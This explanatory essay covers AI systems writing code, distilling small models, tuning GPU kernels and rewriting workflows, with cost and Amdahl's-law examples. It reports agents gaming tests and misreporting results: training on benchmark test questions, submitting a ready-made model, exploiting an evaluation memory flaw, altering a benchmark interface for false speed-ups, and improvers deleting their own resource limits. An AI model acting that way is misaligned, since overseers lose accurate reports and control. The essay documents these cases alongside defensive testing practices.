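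The lesson also doesn't apply when a complete rule exists, because more computation can't improve on a correct sum. It does apply to a model that writes a list of rules for recognising trees. Such a list won't get better as computation gets cheaper, whoever wrote it, whereas a network can learn from more photographs. The model's ideas for the rules would also come largely from human text, so it might well repeat the failures that Sutton describes.

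But even a crude rule can be useful for a while. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps at first, and the harm comes when researchers spend years on it and become attached. But a model can discard a function that took 30,000 tokens to write and replace it a month later.

### Training a small model for one task

The general system can also train a small network to do one task, for example by distillation, in which the small network learns to reproduce a larger model's answers. The trained network is a tool but not a direct program.

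Suppose an energy company receives 50,000 letters a month and wants its staff to read those from angry customers first. A letter takes a large model about 500 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that costs half a cent per letter, or $250 a month. The system could instead train a small model in five steps:

1. **Label examples.** The large model reads 10,000 past letters and marks each one as angry or not, which costs $50.
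2. **Train.** A network with 100 million parameters reads the same letters and gives each a probability of being angry. Training adjusts its parameters to bring these probabilities closer to the labels.
3. **Test.** A person reads 500 other letters, and the system compares the small model's answers with that person's. At 30 seconds a letter and $30 an hour, this costs $125.
4. **Deploy.** The harness sends every new letter to the small model.
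5. **Return doubtful cases.** If the probability is between 10% and 90%, the harness passes the letter to the large model. Suppose this happens with one letter in ten.

A published training run gives an idea of the cost of the second step. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trained a small model to write Python functions. The agent used $4.62 of model calls and worked for 9 hours and 20 minutes with one GPU, which would add about $28 at $3 an hour. A similar run would bring the company's initial cost to $208.

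The small model has a thousandth of the parameters of a large one with 10^11, so suppose it also costs a thousandth as much per letter. The company then saves 0.9 × $0.005 − $0.000005, or about 0.45 cents, on each letter. It breaks even after 208 / 0.004495, or about 46,300 letters, which it reaches within the first month. Over a year of 600,000 letters, it pays $511 instead of $3,000. Of the $511, $300 is for the large model to read the doubtful letters and only $3 is for running the small one, so making the small model even smaller would save almost nothing.

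The small model takes about 10^11 operations to read a letter, compared with 10^14 for the large model. A program that looks for angry words might need 10^5 instructions, but it would often be wrong.

If 5% of letters are angry, a model that marks no letters as angry is right 95% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor test. A random sample of 500 letters contains only about 25 angry ones, too few to tell reliably whether the model finds 76% or 88% of all angry letters. The person should therefore read some extra letters that either model marked as angry.

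The small model also has to be compared with a person's judgement, because if it agrees perfectly with the large model, it has copied the large model's mistakes too. The last step won't catch every error, because a network can be confidently wrong about a kind of letter that was rare in its training examples. For example, if customers start using AI to write their complaints, angry letters may become polite in wording, and the small model may give them a probability of 2% and put them at the bottom of the pile. A monthly check of recent letters would help catch this, as a similar check would for the timesheet function.

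### Agents that train models

Rank and colleagues tested how well agents can train models without human help. Each agent received a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text, and one benchmark on which to improve it. The agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The study used four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks, for a total of 28 combinations.

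The untrained models had a weighted average score of 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to give answers in the right format. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent.

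In a few cases, the agents' specialists beat the developers' general models. On function calling, where a model turns a request into a correctly written tool call, an agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, reached 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. Developers usually spend thousands of GPU-hours on training, but they also have to prepare a model for many other tasks.

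The Gemma result needs some caution because the agent that produced it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained three of the four base models on this benchmark's test questions. A judging model checked for such cheating, and every run it caught received the untrained model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss cases.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on the same seven benchmarks. The table shows SmolLM3-3B scores in percent. An agent trained a separate specialist for each row, while the last column gives the scores of one general model.

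| Task | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Opus 4.8 | Official general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |

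The general model beat both specialists on five of the seven tasks, so a narrow focus doesn't make up for much less training. Function calling has a strict format and an exact test, which probably makes it easier to learn in ten hours than creative writing. These comparisons are between small models of the same size, so they don't show whether a specialist could replace the large model that trained it, which is what matters for saving computation.

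A comparison of that kind exists for the job of training models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 practice tasks from research papers and an evaluation platform, and had stronger models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and the trained model improved. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, on those sessions.

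The fine-tuning raised the model's PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4. The fine-tuned model completed 175 training runs across the 28 combinations, and 35% of them brought an improvement, compared with 21% of GPT-5.5's 522 runs.

This is good evidence that a small specialist can match a much larger general model on a complicated job, although the practice tasks closely resembled the benchmark and GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort. The choice of training examples was also crucial. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the specialist scored 53.3 after training on sessions filtered for both sensible work and improvement, 30.7 with the filter for sensible work alone, and 26.1 with the filter for improvement alone.

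Agents seldom chose on their own to use distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's answers. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this, GLM-5.2 did it in two of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did it in ten. Agents mostly used existing public datasets. That is reasonable for school mathematics, which has large collections of worked answers, but it isn't an option for one energy company's letters, because nobody has published a dataset of them.

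An agent that tests its own tool can also cheat. In the experiments by Rank and colleagues, the judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 included all 448 questions from the science benchmark ten times in its training data. Kimi K2.5, after several failures, submitted a ready-made model and explained in a code comment that its own attempts had produced garbage. The company with the angry letters should therefore keep its 500 test letters where the agent that trains the model can't read them.

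### One general system or many services

If a general system can produce programs and small models for separate tasks, those products might perform most of the tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler described such a future in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence is the ability to develop new services for new tasks. Many writers had instead pictured advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals and improves itself. In Drexler's model, one service might translate, another might design machine parts, and others would carry out AI research and create further services, so the technology as a whole could improve without any single system modifying itself. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and Drexler argued that highly general agents would offer no compelling advantage.

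Four years later, the researcher Matthew Barnett replied that this picture had left out foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. In Barnett's made-up example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating one task costs the same either way, but automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion from scratch and about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Most of the general model's cost comes before the first task, and automation can then spread quickly instead of advancing task by task. Only a few firms could afford to build the general model.

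Barnett still expected some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. A translation service can use a much smaller model, whereas a chief executive's job probably needs the most general model available. The break-even formula also supports some specialisation, since it justifies a dedicated small model for a task that comes up 50,000 times a month, though not for one that comes up 50 times.

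Drexler also revisited the report in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but acknowledged that one language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build than a collection of services, and he thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed. He held that the report's main model still fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular roles by fine-tuning and prompting, and he thought generality made this specialisation easier.

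The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. An agent on PostTrainBench provides the service of developing new services, as Drexler expected. It also starts from a pretrained model, as Barnett's argument requires, and without that model it could achieve very little in ten hours on one chip.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* addresses a different part of the question, whether the system should choose what to compute. Branwen compares "tool AI", which only gives people information, with agents that act. Part of the argument is that there is economic pressure to remove people from decisions. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can at most double the system's speed.

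Choosing actions also makes a system better at thinking. An agent can decide which parts of an input deserve attention, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from and when to use outside software. For example, in statistics, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool AI, since an agent can always refrain from acting and behave like a tool AI.

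The proof assumes, as Branwen states, that the agent has enough data to learn when action doesn't help. Zeng and colleagues' tests with a Python interpreter showed that current models often haven't learned this. Another objection is that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no choice of actions. A system might then consist of a very large passive model and a much simpler part that decides how to use it. That system would still be an agent in Branwen's sense, but its choice of actions would explain less of its intelligence than the essay suggests.

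Branwen's argument supports letting the model decide when to write a program or train a network as a tool, because the model has access to the task and the developer doesn't. The benefit depends on how accurately the model can identify when it needs a tool.

### Replacing learned parts with readable code

Some AI safety researchers have proposed going further and having AI write entire systems as plain code instead of using learned components. A model would begin with a simple program and add each feature or correction as a separate change. People and other models would review and test each change before accepting it. Where plain code performed too badly, the program could call small networks that each do one narrow job, such as detecting petals.

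The main benefit would be inspection. Anyone who reads the Minesweeper program from *AutoHarness* can find the assumption that the board has ten mines and correct it. A network that had learned the same assumption would have no line of code stating it, and correcting the network would probably take more training. Reviewers could also delete a dangerous function from a program before the system ran.

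Supporters of the idea point to the chess program Stockfish, which used no neural network before 2020 and was already far stronger than any human player. While it was still plain code, it gained more than 700 points on the Elo rating scale, and its length hardly changed. By the Elo formula, a player with a 700-point advantage has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) ≈ 0.98

out of 1 per game. So it is possible to improve a program enormously without making it unreadably long. But chess has exact rules, and a program can look ahead by applying them. A photograph of a tree offers nothing similar.

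The supporters also ran a small trial with photographs. They trained separate small networks to detect parts of a flower, such as petals and the central disk, and combined them according to an explicit description of how the parts fit together. The combined system recognised one type of flower with just under 80% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%. A single small network trained in the ordinary way scored 92%. One early attempt with one type of flower is too little evidence to settle the question, but the result fits Sutton's account of computer vision.

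The central objection is that much of what a network can do may not fit in code that people can read. Supporters respond by estimating how much code would be needed. A person who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that is 100 million lines, which they compare to the size of macOS. One reviewer reading 500 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years, so a large team could read it all, especially with AI's help.

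This estimate's assumption of ten lines per concept is doubtful. Nobody knows how to express even the single concept "tree" in ten lines. A model could write a much longer program with a million numerical thresholds for colour and shape. Each line would be easy to read, but a reviewer would have no idea why one threshold was 0.31 and not 0.35, and people have the same difficulty with a network's parameters.

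The supporters argue that their plan respects the bitter lesson because models would use large amounts of computation to search for the code. Sutton's essay does name search as one of the two methods that scale. But the search might not find a short program, and Sutton's remark about endless complexity suggests that it often wouldn't.

Readable code can also hide harmful behaviour. Programmers have held a contest for code that looks innocent but does something harmful, and a model that writes millions of lines has many places to put such a flaw. Strict style rules make these flaws harder to hide. For example, safety standards for spacecraft software require nearly every loop to have a fixed maximum number of iterations, so that a checking program can confirm that the loop ends.

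For many tasks, readable code can do only part of the work. The energy company's system could use plain code to find a letter's date and account number, look up earlier complaints and route the letter. A reviewer could check that code line by line. The small network would still classify the tone, and the company could check its classifications only by testing it on more letters.

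## Using optimisation knowledge on the software that runs the model

Nobody knows of a short program that can replace a network for judging the tone of letters. But a model that can write code can rewrite the software that runs the network. The speedup depends on how far the existing software falls short of what the hardware can do. Careless code may become thousands of times faster, while code that experts have already tuned may gain only a few per cent.

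### What performance engineers know

The choice of algorithm often matters most. To find duplicates among a million invoice numbers, a program can compare every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the numbers first puts duplicates next to each other and reduces the work to about 20 million comparisons. The slides of *Algorithm Engineering Lecture 2* (2026) put correctness first, then the algorithm, then data structures and memory layout, and then measurement and finer adjustments.

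Memory layout affects speed because a processor reads main memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, and keeps recent blocks in a cache, a small, fast memory nearby. In an MIT lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Chen (2025) gives timings for a C program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Its three nested loops can run in any order without affecting correctness, but the fastest order took 178 seconds and the slowest 3,057. In the fastest order, the innermost loop moves along a row and uses all eight numbers in each block it fetches, while in the slowest it moves down a column and uses only one number from each block before moving to the next.

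Engineers also divide work among a processor's cores. Within each core, vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Another technique, fusion, combines consecutive operations into one kernel. A network may multiply two matrices and then normalise the result, which means rescaling it to a standard range. With separate kernels, the first writes the product to main memory and the second reads it back. For a product with 4,096 rows and columns at two bytes per number, a combined kernel avoids moving 67 million bytes. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that fused a matrix multiplication with a normalisation in this way. The system made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development from weeks to hours. Human experts might have thought of the combination, but finding block sizes that keep the data on the chip takes a lot of trial and error.

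### From Python to hand-tuned code

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that better software, algorithms and chip designs will have to provide the gains that once came from shrinking transistors. Their best-known example starts with a few lines of Python that multiply two matrices of the size Chen used. Raja Koduri (2020) of Intel reproduced the example's stages in a talk.

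| Version | Speed-up over Python | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | – |
| Java | 11 | 11 |
| C | 47 | 4.3 |
| Loops divided among the cores | 366 | 7.8 |
| Work split repeatedly into smaller blocks | 6,727 | 18 |
| Vector instructions added by the compiler | 23,224 | 3.5 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 62,806 | 2.7 |

Every version performs the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. Moving to Java and C removes most of the interpreter's work. Splitting the matrices into small blocks lets the program reuse numbers while they are still in the cache. The last step uses instructions specific to Intel's processors.

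Speeding up an existing program usually saves little, but it saved a lot in this example because the Python version used almost none of the machine's capacity. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) reports a separate run of the experiment in which the time fell from almost six hours to 0.39 seconds, a speed-up of 53,292 times. The final program reached 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so no program that does the same arithmetic could run more than 2.4 times as fast on that machine. Intel's ready-made library took about as long as the hand-tuned code, so a model that recognised the task could get nearly the whole gain by calling the library.

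Schardl also shows why tuning for a particular chip requires measurement. On a newer machine, each core has 32 vector registers that hold eight numbers apiece. One version of the program keeps a block of 8 by 24 results in 24 of these registers and uses a few others for the inputs. A second version halved the number of reads from the fastest cache by rearranging numbers inside the registers, but it was slower, taking 0.063 seconds instead of 0.052. On that chip, only one execution port can rearrange numbers, and that port also has to do arithmetic.

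### One round of an automated optimiser

A system that can try many variants and time each one is well suited to such surprises. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this with Gemini models. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change and writes a function that scores each new version.

Suppose the program is a kernel that multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in square blocks, or tiles, and the system has to choose their width. With tiles of width T, the kernel reads about 2 × 4,096³ / T numbers from main memory. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 cuts this from 2.1 billion to 1.1 billion. But two input tiles and one output tile have to fit in the chip's fast memory. At two bytes per number, they take 98 kilobytes at width 128 and 393 kilobytes at width 256, which is too much if the chip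 has only 256. One round could go as follows:

1. **Propose.** The system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with its scores and a few other programs as inspiration. The model replies with an edit that changes the width from 64 to 128.
2. **Compile.** The system applies the edit and compiles the code. If this fails, the version goes no further.
3. **Check results.** The new kernel multiplies random matrices, and the system compares the products with those of the original kernel.
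4. **Time.** The kernel runs on the real chip with matrices of several shapes.
5. **Select.** If the new version is correct and scores well, it goes into the database, and later rounds can build on it.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, explains that selection also preserves variety. The database can keep programs that differ in length or complexity, so the search doesn't settle too early on one design. In the tile example, the search might try 256 in a later round without success, then find that a rectangular tile works better than either square.

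AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to propose many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally suggest better ones. It first runs tests that need little computation and reserves more demanding ones for promising versions. The search needs thousands of model outputs, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system. Testing a single proposal can still take up to about 100 hours of machine time.

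### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The system wrote a short program that chooses tile sizes for matrices of any shape. The search used half of the matrix shapes collected from real users, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new program than with the one experts had designed, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

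Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, explains the difference. If a part of a job takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s

The job therefore gets shorter by f(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23, 1 − 1/s is 0.187, so a 1% saving implies that the kernel had taken f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5.3%. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the implied share is 4.3%.

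A 1% saving is still valuable because it takes a day off a 100-day training run. Some energy studies found break-even points of hundreds of thousands of runs, but such a kernel runs so often that it can pass even those quickly. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months for the same kind of work.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a standard way to compute attention, by 32% in a model that Google runs on GPUs. If that kernel took 20% of the model's running time, the speedup would cut the total by about 4.8%. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

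Another result concerned Google's data centres. A job needs both processor cores and memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the number of cores the job needs divided by the number free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c equals m. The formula therefore favours machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free cores and free memory.

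Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 8 cores and 128 gigabytes free scores −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, so the second keeps enough cores to make use of its large memory. After Google adopted the formula, measurements showed that it recovers 0.7% of the company's total computing capacity on average. This is a smaller percentage gain than the kernel's, but it applies to the whole fleet.

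The newest figures come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published in May. Google now regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system to help design its next generation of AI chips, which include one of the circuits the system proposed. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a cache should discard, which had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. None of these figures measures the effect on the cost of running a model.

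Some outside users reported larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the software company Schrödinger made both training and using its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the changes at Klarna must have affected work that took at least half of the original training time, and those at Schrödinger at least three quarters. Google DeepMind doesn't say how well tuned the original code was, so inefficient starting points may explain much of the difference from Gemini's 1%. Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

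### False speed-ups

A system that searches for high scores will also find mistakes in the way people measure them. KernelBench, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model can write faster GPU kernels for 250 pieces of neural network code written with the PyTorch library. Its main measure is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the original. If a model writes kernels for 100 tasks, and 60 are correct but only 15 of those are more than twice as fast, its score for p = 2 is 15%.

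The benchmark tests correctness by comparing outputs on random inputs, within a tolerance, which is weaker than a proof. For some of the original tasks, the output barely depended on the input, so a kernel could skip most of the calculation and still pass.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The slow kernel apparently reused memory where the test had left the right answer. Sakana withdrew the claims and tightened its tests.

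In *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes several false speed-ups that an agent produced in one project. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol work for a month on a regular-expression engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as "any date". The agent could test its engine on rebar, a large public benchmark, and had instructions not to tune the code to the test at the expense of other uses (overfitting). It reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's standard engine, which is one of the fastest available.

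Luu then tried the engine on a held-out test, a set of searches the agent had not used. It was ten times slower than the Rust engine, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up on them. When Luu told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out test, it made more general improvements, and the engine ended up about 2.4 times slower than the Rust engine. On the tests Luu considered most relevant, it was four times slower. Mentioning the held-out test worked better than forbidding overfitting, though Luu doesn't know whether this would hold for other projects.

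The original result on rebar, that the engine was 1.4 times faster than Rust's, was also wrong. The agent had changed the interface through which the benchmark called the engine, which allowed shortcuts that the other engines couldn't take. With the proper interface, the engine was 1.5 times slower than Rust's. After a few more hours of work, the agent reported that the engine was 1.28 times faster, but Luu found further cheating within a minute. In one test, which involved counting how often a certain pattern occurred, the engine returned the answer without reading the text. Once Luu had fixed these problems, the engine was 1.4 times slower. Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that some numbers may be wrong, but the evidence of cheating doesn't depend on exact timings.

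People who test kernels have adopted checks against these problems:

- They clear the memory before each run and use new random inputs, so that a kernel can't return an old answer.
- They wait for all work on the GPU to finish before they stop the clock, because a kernel can otherwise leave part of its work running in the background.
- They test matrix shapes and values that the optimiser hasn't seen.
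- They compare the result with the hardware's physical limit. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs at least 0.14 milliseconds for the 137 billion operations in the matrix example. If a kernel that claims to perform them all finishes in 0.01 milliseconds, something is wrong.

Measurements made in good faith can also mislead. Schardl found that the MIT experiment had timed only the first call to Intel's library, which took 0.41 seconds, while later calls took 0.30 seconds. The hand-tuned program had seemed slightly faster than the library, but it took 30% longer than those later calls.

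Another safeguard is to restrict what the model can change. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies, distinguishes systems in which a model chooses among valid options from those in which it rewrites code directly. A poor choice among valid options can make a program slower but not incorrect, whereas rewritten code needs a separate check for correctness. However, a model that can only choose can't discover an optimisation that isn't among its options.

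Google's tile-size program is the safer kind, since any tile size gives the same mathematical operation. The data-centre formula is also safe, because it only ranks machines that already have room for the job. The FlashAttention work was riskier, because AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code. The researchers compared every edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

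### Small gains at a low price

Small gains can be worthwhile if they take little effort. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, also from 2026, Luu tried to speed up ripgrep, a program that searches files for text. Luu's coding agent uses it constantly. About one search in a hundred took nearly a minute or longer, and the longest took almost two hours.

In the first experiment, ripgrep started searching in the usual way while the new engine translated the search pattern into machine code in the background, then switched to the machine code when it was ready. A few simple searches became two to four times as fast, but the gain on a representative set of held-out searches was about 7%. In the second experiment, an agent tuned the engine to a sample of Luu's searches. After one round, the engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on Luu's other searches, and the agent was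 still improving it.

Luu points out that a different algorithm, such as one that uses an index, would probably help far more. An index lists in advance where text occurs, so a search doesn't have to read every file. About 94% of the search patterns occurred only once, so saving old answers would rarely help, but the agent often returned to the same files, so an index of them could be reused. The agent tuned the engine as instructed, and only Luu questioned whether searching file by file was the right method.

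Luu estimates that the cost of such optimisation work has fallen about a thousandfold, based on the price of tokens and the pay of a senior engineer who did similar work on Microsoft's Bing search engine. A 2% improvement that takes $20,000 of an engineer's time saves money only if the program uses more than $1 million of computing over its life. If the same improvement costs $20, the threshold is $1,000. Many more programs are therefore worth tuning, although each gain is as small as before.

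The estimate is rough and leaves out much of the work of checking. Luu finds that current models are poor at designing experiments, so a person still has to set up reliable tests. With closer supervision, the engineer Eddie Aftandilian used agents to build a regular-expression library in spare time. Aftandilian and colleagues at Google had earlier wanted such a library but decided against it because they expected it to take two engineer-years. The agents wrote the code, while Aftandilian broke down the tasks, reviewed the results and redirected the agents when necessary.

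On a well-defined problem, a model may need less help. Luu describes how the performance engineer Jamie Brandon tried a public optimisation exercise from Anthropic, then had Claude continue from the result. Claude got a much better score, partly with changes Brandon had thought of but not got to, and partly with others Brandon would have tried only after weeks of work. Another agent did about as well starting from scratch.

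### Whether a better exponent helps

Faster kernels usually do the same arithmetic more efficiently, but an algorithm can also reduce the amount of arithmetic. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices by splitting each into four blocks and using seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this on ever smaller blocks replaces the standard 2n³ operations for n-by-n matrices with a multiple of n^2.81. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than two rounds of Strassen's method.

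Theorists have pushed the exponent much lower. Nearly all later records, which reached about 2.37, combine an algorithm by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd with a technique called the laser method, as Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024) explains. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that lowers the exponent to 9/4, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can go lower, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The best possible methods therefore need about n^2.25 operations for very large n.

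The exponent describes how the work grows with n but leaves out the constant factor. If the new method's constant is K times that of the standard method, the new method needs fewer operations only when n^0.75 > K, which means n > K^(4/3).

| K | Smallest n at which the new method needs fewer operations | Memory for one such matrix at two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 464 | 0.4 megabytes |
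| 10,000 | 215,000 | 93 gigabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 20 petabytes |

Large language models mostly use matrices with thousands or tens of thousands of rows. For n = 8,192, the new method would need fewer operations only if the constant K were below about 860. Nobody uses earlier record-setting methods in practice because their constants are too large. The proof of the exponent doesn't by itself provide a method with a small constant, so it gives little reason to expect faster kernels soon.

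An asymptotically faster way to multiply matrices might not run faster in practice, even if its constant factor were moderate. AI chips have circuits built for the standard method, and the alternatives tend to need extra additions, more data movement and more care with rounding errors, which matter when each number has only 8 or 16 bits. Strassen's simpler method can beat well-tuned libraries on large matrices, but one round of it removes only an eighth of the multiplications.

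A better exponent would also not speed up a chip that generates text for a single user. At each step, the chip multiplies every parameter matrix by one list of numbers, not by another large matrix. This takes little arithmetic, and the chip spends most of its time fetching the parameters from memory.

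## Rewriting the workflow, and how far the gains compound

A faster kernel shortens each pass through the network. A model can also reduce the number of passes by rewriting its workflow. Once a system starts working on its own harness, each gain could in principle make the next one easier to find.

### A ten-step workflow

Suppose the energy company has a large model answer complaint letters in ten steps, with a separate call for each step. Before anyone changes the workflow, the harness records the average tokens and time per step over a few hundred letters.

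| Step | Tokens | Seconds | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the account number and date | 600 | 2 | code |
| Look up the account | 500 | 2 | code |
| List earlier complaints | 1,500 | 4 | code |
| Recalculate the disputed bill | 2,000 | 12 | code |
| Set the deadline for a reply | 400 | 2 | code |
| Identify the topic | 600 | 2 | smaller model |
| Judge the tone | 600 | 2 | smaller model |
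| Decide what to offer the customer | 1,800 | 10 | none |
| Write the reply | 1,400 | 12 | none |
| Format and file the reply | 600 | 2 | code |

The ten steps take 50 seconds and 10,000 tokens, which cost 10 cents at $10 per million. Recalculating the bill takes the most tokens, although it only means multiplying meter readings by a tariff and adding fixed charges. The model writes functions for this step and five others, and tests them on the recorded letters. If a function's output differs from the recorded answer, somebody has to check which is wrong, because the old workflow also made mistakes.

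A smaller model takes over the topic and tone steps. It costs a twentieth as much per token and runs twice as fast. The large model keeps the other two steps, which no known short program can do.

Suppose the functions pass one letter in ten back to the large model, for example because the account number is handwritten, and the model does all six steps for that letter. In a second round, the model extends the functions to more kinds of letter, and they pass back only one in fifty.

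| Cost and time per letter | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps turned into code | 5.60 cents, 24 s | 0.56 cents, 2.5 s | 0.11 cents, 0.6 s |
| Two steps moved to a smaller model | 1.20 cents, 4 s | 0.06 cents, 2 s | 0.06 cents, 2 s |
| Two steps left with the large model | 3.20 cents, 22 s | 3.20 cents, 22 s | 3.20 cents, 22 s |
| Total | 10.00 cents, 50 s | 3.82 cents, 26.5 s | 3.37 cents, 24.6 s |

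The first round cuts the cost per letter by 62%, and the second cuts the remaining cost by 12%. If each round takes 500,000 tokens of work, or $5, the first breaks even after 81 letters and the second after about 1,100. A third round could save at most 0.17 cents per letter, so it would need at least 2,900 letters to break even. At 50,000 letters a month, the company would recover the cost of all three rounds within days. But by Amdahl's law, work on the other eight steps cannot reduce the cost per letter below the 3.2 cents spent on the two remaining calls.

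Time savings are limited in a similar way. If an employee spends a minute approving each reply, the first round shortens the whole process from 110 seconds to 86.5, a reduction of only 21%. Further savings would have to come from the approval step or from the two remaining calls, which could use shorter prompts, a cheaper model or better serving software.

### Systems that rewrite their own harness

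In this example, the model improves a workflow for letters, but its method of finding improvements stays the same. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 improve the method as well. They started with an improver, a program that takes a task and a first solution and tries to return a better one. This program prompted GPT-4 for several candidates and kept the highest-scoring one.

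An improver also gets a score, called its meta-utility, which is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Since the improver is itself code with a score, it can work on its own source:

I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds, û is the meta-utility and L is the language model. Scoring each candidate improver requires running it on all the tasks, so the computation multiplies quickly.

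In the main test task, the program had to predict whether a hidden subset of the bits in a ten-bit string contained an odd number of 1s, after learning from examples that included some wrong labels. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate good solutions. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, scores fell, so a model can make its own harness worse.

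An improver from the fourth round then beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed for. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on logic formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4's weights never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues don't call the result full recursive self-improvement.

In early trials, the improver's prompt stated the limits on running time and model calls, but later versions of the improver deleted those instructions. The researchers moved the limits into the description of the score, outside the code that GPT-4 was rewriting.

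### The Darwin Gödel Machine

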